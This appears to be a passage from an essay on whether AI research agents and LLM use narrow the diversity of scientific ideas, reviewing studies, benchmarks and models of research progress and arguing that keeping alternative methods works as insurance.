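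*The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) found that grant proposals with more LLM-written text tended to differ less from recently funded projects. It estimated LLM use in proposals to two US agencies, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and ranked each year's proposals by how much they differed from projects the same agency had funded the year before. High LLM use was associated with a rank about 5 percentile points lower than low use among NSF awards, and about 4 points lower among NIH awards. The analysis compared investigators with themselves over time, so the difference is not merely because less original people use LLMs.

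Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports that the published study covers 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 awards from 2021 to 2025. The link between LLM use and less original proposals could still arise because people use LLMs for their more routine proposals. Ranking projects within each year also can't show whether the whole set became more alike, since the average rank is the same every year. At the NIH, proposals with more LLM use were also more likely to win funding, so researchers there may have a reason to keep using LLMs even if their proposals become more conventional. The NSF data showed no link between LLM use and funding.

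*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of scientists who use AI, and the basis for James Evans's view that AI tools are narrowing science. It covers 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, but not computer science or mathematics. Hao and colleagues trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, drew batches of papers that used AI and papers that didn't, and measured the diameter of the region each batch covered in an embedding space. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. The same pattern appeared in over 70% of the more than 200 smaller fields within the six sciences.

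Hao and colleagues' comparison shows that papers using AI cover less ground than papers that don't. This is a more modest claim than theirs, that AI shrinks the range of topics scientists study. Only 0.75% of the papers used AI, so the narrowness of those papers can have had little direct effect on the range of natural science as a whole. The gap might arise because people who adopt any specialised tool gather around the problems it suits. That can't be the full explanation, because *When AI Meets Science* found no such gap between papers using other methods and papers reporting none.

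The incentives for individual scientists to use AI are clearer than its effect on science as a whole. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Some of this may reflect which scientists chose to use AI, although the advantages in papers and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers. These rewards will probably draw more scientists towards the data-rich problems where AI works well.

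Most of the tools in question predate LLMs. Support vector machines and convolutional networks were among the most common, and neither proposes research ideas. If those tools narrowed science, they probably did so by making some problems easier to study than others. LLMs may narrow it in another way, by suggesting similar ideas to many people. Hao and colleagues' early data on LLMs fit the older pattern but cover only a few years. In computer science, Bekkerman and colleagues found no clear change after 2022 in how quickly papers were becoming more alike.

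### Style, old models and unfinished ideas

LLMs have recognisable habits of style, which could make their ideas look more alike than they are. Tang and Yang reduced this problem by having one LLM extract the research question and method from every document, human or machine, and comparing only those extracts. This also removes most of the difference between a proposal and a finished paper with results. An LLM's phrasing could survive the extraction, so style may still account for part of the 7.5%. But Chen and colleagues sorted ideas into categories, which depend much less on wording, and found a larger difference. The grant study tested this directly by having an LLM rewrite existing abstracts, and the new versions were on average almost exactly as distinctive as the originals. Style alone is unlikely to explain the pattern.

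The age of the models is a more serious limitation. Four of Tang and Yang's five LLMs are small, with between 8 and 35 billion parameters. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, is much more capable, but because of its cost they used it in only 2,400 of 232,800 runs, all with starting papers from 2022. OpenAI has since replaced it with the GPT-6 models.

Stronger LLMs did not consistently produce more varied ideas in these studies. Among Tang and Yang's four small LLMs, the larger ones came closer to the human baseline, but GPT-5.4 had the widest gap of all, at 0.518 against 0.585 for the matching human papers. Chen and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families, and in every family the larger one concentrated more heavily on a few reasons for doing research. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are among the stronger LLMs in that study, were the closest to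 people in their reasons. How companies train their models may matter more than size. These results don't show how varied the newest models' ideas are.

They also don't show what agents could do if someone set out to make them different. Telling each agent to be original is a weak way to do that, because they can all follow the instruction and arrive at the same idea. A system that compares all the ideas before it accepts another has a better chance. *IDEAgent* (2026) describes one such approach, in which several agents search for ideas that are both good and different. It argues that existing systems pursue quality or diversity separately, and so tend to produce either close variations or a large set of trivial and unsound ideas. Any attempt to close the gap with people would face this trade-off, since random ideas would be very varied but mostly worthless.

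The comparison with people has the same difficulty, because the extra variety in human ideas could consist of good ideas that AI misses or bad ones that AI avoids. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) examines this question for creativity more generally. Published papers are a fairly demanding human baseline in this respect because reviewers have rejected many bad ideas, whereas the agents' ideas had not been screened.

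AI agents' completed research could be even narrower than their proposals if their most unusual ideas are the ones that fail, or wider if surprising results lead them to new questions. *Autonomous Research Agents* reports that when researchers carried out both LLM and human ideas, the ideas rated highly for novelty did not hold up. Human projects also change along the way, so some of the variety in published papers may have appeared only after the work began.

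*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) tests how similar agents' work is when they carry out whole empirical studies, which it says nobody had tested directly before. The agents used diverse methods but got consistent results. This is some evidence that agents do not always work alike once they have a question to answer. But the study is limited to social science and tells us little about which questions agents would choose. For AI research, the most useful next test would be to give agents and researchers the same starting papers, let both carry out their best ideas, and compare the finished work.

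## Whether a narrow range of ideas slows progress

Tang and Yang found that agents' ideas are somewhat more alike than people's, and most human AI researchers already work within deep learning. Either kind of narrowness slows progress only if some of the ideas nobody tried would have led to advances.

A varied set of ideas can be more likely to produce a success than a set of better ideas that are all alike. Suppose one team has ten ideas that each have a 30% chance of working but are so similar that they all succeed or fail together. That team has a 30% chance of at least one success. A team with ten ideas that each have only a 20% chance, but succeed or fail independently, has an 89% chance. Real ideas fall somewhere between these extremes, and quality can come at the expense of variety. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* found that in groups of LLM agents, stronger models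 produced better individual ideas, but each further idea added less variety.

Researchers can measure the practical value of variety more easily with agents than with people, because they can run the same agent hundreds of times but cannot repeat the history of AI.

### Experiments with research agents

FML-bench gives agents a working research program and asks them to improve on an established method, such as one that lets a network learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. In the first version of *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested three agents on eight tasks, allowing up to 100 steps per run. They turned the code from each step into an embedding and measured exploration as the average distance of these embeddings from their centre.

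When agents used the same model, those that explored more widely tended to do better. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, The AI Scientist, which tries many directions in parallel, had a diversity score of 20.9 and got the best result on four tasks, while AIDE, which builds a tree of solutions, had a score of 18.4 and got the best result on two. With GPT-5, the two agents were almost equally diverse, and each got the best result on one task. But when the agent stayed the same and the model changed, more diversity did not always go with better results. The AI Scientist explored more widely with GPT-5 than with Gemini, but it got more of the best results with Gemini.

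Diversity correlated positively with results on five of the eight tasks. The correlation was 0.84 for learning without forgetting and 0.63 for learning from few examples, but slightly negative for estimating causal effects (−0.20) and protecting privacy (−0.13). Each figure comes from only 15 runs, which mix different agents and models. The third agent, Claude Code, explored least and did worse than the others overall, but on average it stopped after about 7 of its 100 steps. An agent that stops early will explore little and improve little whether or not diversity helps, so some of the positive correlations may come from unfinished runs.

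The second version of the benchmark, from May 2026, is a better test. Zou and colleagues compared six agents on 18 tasks, giving every agent the same model and code editor and running it three times on each task. Across the 324 runs, the number of distinct kinds of solution an agent tried had a correlation of 0.01 with its final improvement. The first version's measure of exploration had a correlation of 0.09, too weak to rule out chance.

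Agents did slightly better if they moved far from the starting code and kept to a few directions. OpenEvolve, which maintains a population of solutions and makes new ones from them, tried the most kinds of solution per valid step. But it stayed closest to the starting code, so its variety came with little disparity, and it finished fourth.

The correlation of 0.01 could hide a real effect of variety within each task, because Zou and colleagues pooled all 18 tasks, which differ widely in how much improvement is possible. Every agent averaged an improvement of at least 0.79 on a task about making a model forget some of its data, but none averaged more than 0.014 on one about recognising objects in unfamiliar kinds of picture.

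The comparison between simple and elaborate search is more informative. An agent called Autoresearch keeps a change only if it immediately improves the score. Its average improvement was 0.192, almost the same as the 0.193 of a newer AI Scientist that searches a tree of possibilities. Autoresearch ranked first on tasks where small changes often helped and sixth on tasks where they seldom did. Zou and colleagues divided the tasks this way after seeing the results, so the pattern needs to be confirmed on new tasks. They also built an agent that starts like Autoresearch but explores several branches once its score stops rising, and it had the highest average improvement, 0.208.

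A whole field might try the same plan, working on whatever gives the best results now and broadening when the gains stop. The agent can broaden easily because it has saved its earlier candidates and can return to any of them immediately. A field would have to find people who still understood the alternatives, rebuild the software, and train everyone else. It might also fail to notice that it had stalled, if François Chollet is right that spending enough money on scale can always produce a little more improvement.

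### What agents lose when their ideas are similar

In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) analyzed 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle. For each agent, they recorded the kinds of model it planned to train in its first few ideas and measured their variety using Shannon entropy. Agents with more varied plans tended to earn medals more often, with a correlation of 0.57. Because a correlation can't show that variety causes success, they also reduced variety on purpose.

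Much of that correlation could come from differences between the LLMs. Agents using the three stronger LLMs planned an average of 3.5 different kinds of model per task, compared with 2.8 for agents using the three weaker ones. A capable LLM may both know more methods and be better at using them.

For the controlled test, Audran-Reiss and colleagues ran two agents on 22 tasks, both using the LLM DeepSeek R1. They replaced the instructions that encouraged variety with ones that asked for similar ideas. The share of tasks on which an agent's first five ideas used at most two kinds of model rose from 40% to 70%. One agent's medal rate fell from 45.5% to 38.6%, and the other's from 47.0% to 38.6%.

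About half of this decline came from two tasks on converting written English and Russian into the words people would say aloud. The agents with similar ideas repeatedly tried to use a language model called T5 and ran out of time. The others sometimes failed with T5 too, but had different ideas to fall back on. Variety therefore helped largely because it gave agents alternatives when they failed to program an idea successfully.

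This benefit has probably shrunk since, because agents have become much better at coding. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expected that, but thought variety would become more important as a way to stop an agent from putting all its effort into one unproductive direction. They could not test this effect separately. The change in instructions also removed a cue to start with a simple idea and make later ones more complex, so some of the decline may come from losing easy starting points.

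Better ideas can also improve results without any increase in variety. In *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a small LLM to advise a coding agent, rewarding it whenever its advice improved the agent's score. On 51 other competitions, the agent's average score rose from 53.2 to 58.4 out of 100. After training, more of the advice was about preparing data and choosing features, and less was about changing the model or how to train it. But based on the paper's reported shares for six categories, the effective number of kinds of advice stayed at about 5. These categories are too broad to show whether the advice within each became more repetitive.

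### Attention in large fields

Unlike an agent working on a set task, a researcher has to persuade others that an idea deserves attention, and this may become harder as a field grows. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. They found that when a field publishes many papers a year, citations go disproportionately to papers that are already well cited, and the list of the most cited papers hardly changes. New papers are also less likely to become highly cited or to disrupt earlier work. Chu and Evans suggest that readers faced with too many papers fall back on well-known ones.

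Later work has cast some doubt on measures of disruption, which depend on whether papers that cite a work also cite that work's references. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported a long decline in disruptive papers and patents. Vincent Holst and colleagues replied in 2024 that the decline came from database entries with no recorded references, but Park and his co-authors dispute this. Their disagreement is about change over time, while Chu and Evans compare fields of different sizes. Chu and Evans's findings on citations also do not depend on the disruption measure.

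Their result is harder to apply to AI. Their explanation depends on the number of papers, so a large field could settle on old work even if its topics were varied, and a small one could be narrow without settling. AI also looks like an exception in some ways. Diffusion models, for example, became a major topic within about three years, which would be unlikely in a field that ignored new ideas. But these models are neural networks trained by backpropagation. The field may quickly adopt new ideas that fit its existing tools while giving little attention to those that don't, and overall citation counts would not distinguish the two kinds of idea.

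### How fast AI is improving

Recent measurements show rapid progress in AI, which one might not expect if convergence had seriously slowed research. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, but outsiders have also estimated rapid gains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so reaching a given level of capability takes about a sixth of the computation a year later.

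This is good evidence that a field concentrated on one approach can keep finding better methods. It also means ideas matter more than a quick reading of the Bitter Lesson suggests. The more progress depends on better algorithms rather than more chips, the more missing a good idea could slow it.

Progress also seems to have sped up. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, a measure of how badly each model predicts text it has not seen, in this case the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a model and the amount of its training data, would suggest a slowdown.

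In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, proposes a less dramatic explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve includes progress that would otherwise have appeared earlier, and its slope is weak evidence of how fast the field can keep advancing.

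Broader measures show an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a LessWrong thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Both may have got the same boost from reasoning at different times.

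Reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, which companies apply after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on capability and GPT-4o scored 127.

Reinforcement learning was a separate line of research for decades and has remained a small share of papers at the leading conferences. Combining it with the dominant method produced one of the largest recent gains, as people who value diversity would expect. But large companies had funded reinforcement learning for years, and it already relied on deep networks, so it had not been neglected. The example shows the value of keeping several strong lines of research going, but it doesn't show that the field needed more of them than it had.

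Pretraining loss also measures progress only within the field's current approach. It applies to systems that assign probabilities to text, so a very different kind of AI might have no comparable figure. A faster fall in loss shows that language models are improving quickly, but it doesn't show how they compare with kinds of AI that nobody has built.

### Early speed and later results

Agreement among researchers can speed up a community's early progress but lead to worse results later. Fazelpour and colleagues found this in their simulation of 100 research teams, each making 20 decisions, ten of which AI could advise on. Uniform advice gave communities an early lead. When each team could explore only five decisions by itself, some of the benefit lasted. When each could explore 15, the early lead often turned into a loss, because teams had settled on a good solution before finding a better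 one. Uniform advice reduced diversity by 25% on average, including in cases where final results improved, so losing variety was not always harmful.

Tailored advice usually did better than random variation because it fitted the team receiving it. In the random version, the AI passed on ten choices from a team picked from the best tenth. Those choices had worked with that team's other ten decisions but could fail with another team's. The tailored version found the single change that would most improve the receiving team's own strategy. Fazelpour and colleagues also tried copying all ten choices from whichever team's choices suited the receiving team best. This too substantially outperformed uniform advice, which suggests that fit made the difference. Random variation did slightly better than tailored advice only when the two groups of decisions were completely independent. The main flaw in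 these simulations is that the AI has exact information about what each change would achieve, which no real adviser has.

### Variety as insurance

Nobody can tell from AI's current rate of progress what a broader field would have achieved, because there is no such field to compare it with. A broader field might have moved more slowly by spreading its effort over methods that led nowhere, or it might have found something better than the transformer years ago. Although a narrow field may be faster now, variety could still be worth keeping as insurance against today's methods stalling, even if they never do.

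An invented example shows why the benefit of keeping alternatives would be hard to see. Three fields would each make 10 units of progress a year if they put all their effort into the main method. The first does so, the second keeps 2% of its effort for alternatives, and the third keeps 10%. If the main method stops improving after five years, the first field needs six years to get an alternative working, the second needs three, and the third needs two.

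| Total progress | Nothing on alternatives | 2% on alternatives | 10% on alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 years | 50 | 49 | 45 |
| After 15 years, if the main method keeps improving | 150 | 147 | 135 |
| After 15 years, if it stops after year 5 | 90 | 118 | 117 |
| Chance of stopping above which the alternatives pay off | – | 10% | 36% |

For the first five years, the narrowest field leads whether or not its main method is about to stall, so comparing the three fields in year five would make work on alternatives look like a waste. The small reserve provides nearly all the protection of the large one for a fifth of the effort. That result depends on the invented rebuilding times, but backpropagation survived because a small group kept working on it, which suggests that a modest reserve can sometimes be enough.

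The economic models of research suggest that each researcher and company has a reason to leave the alternatives to others, so a field may not keep even 2% on them. A company can also switch by copying a rival that has found something better, as long as the rival publishes it or the rival's staff change jobs. But copying doesn't help if every company chose the same approach.

The main method may also have to stop for reasons other than diminishing returns. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the search for shared measures but sees drawbacks in relying on loss. According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's concerns, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement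 learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and companies could use the wait to find better ways to train models. A limit might therefore lead companies to study a wider range of methods, though the added methods would not necessarily be safer.

If LLMs proved too dangerous to develop further and there were no alternatives, researchers would have to either wait years for a replacement or continue with a method they knew was unsafe. Competition would push companies to continue. Stopping would be easier if a workable alternative already existed, so pursuing a variety of approaches has a safety benefit as well as reducing lost progress.

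Automation could make this insurance less necessary by making neglected methods faster to rebuild. In the example, if agents cut the first field's delay from six years to one, the field would reach 140 even after the main method stopped improving. But those agents would themselves be LLMs. If people were leaving LLMs because they could not trust them, relying on them to build the replacement would be risky.
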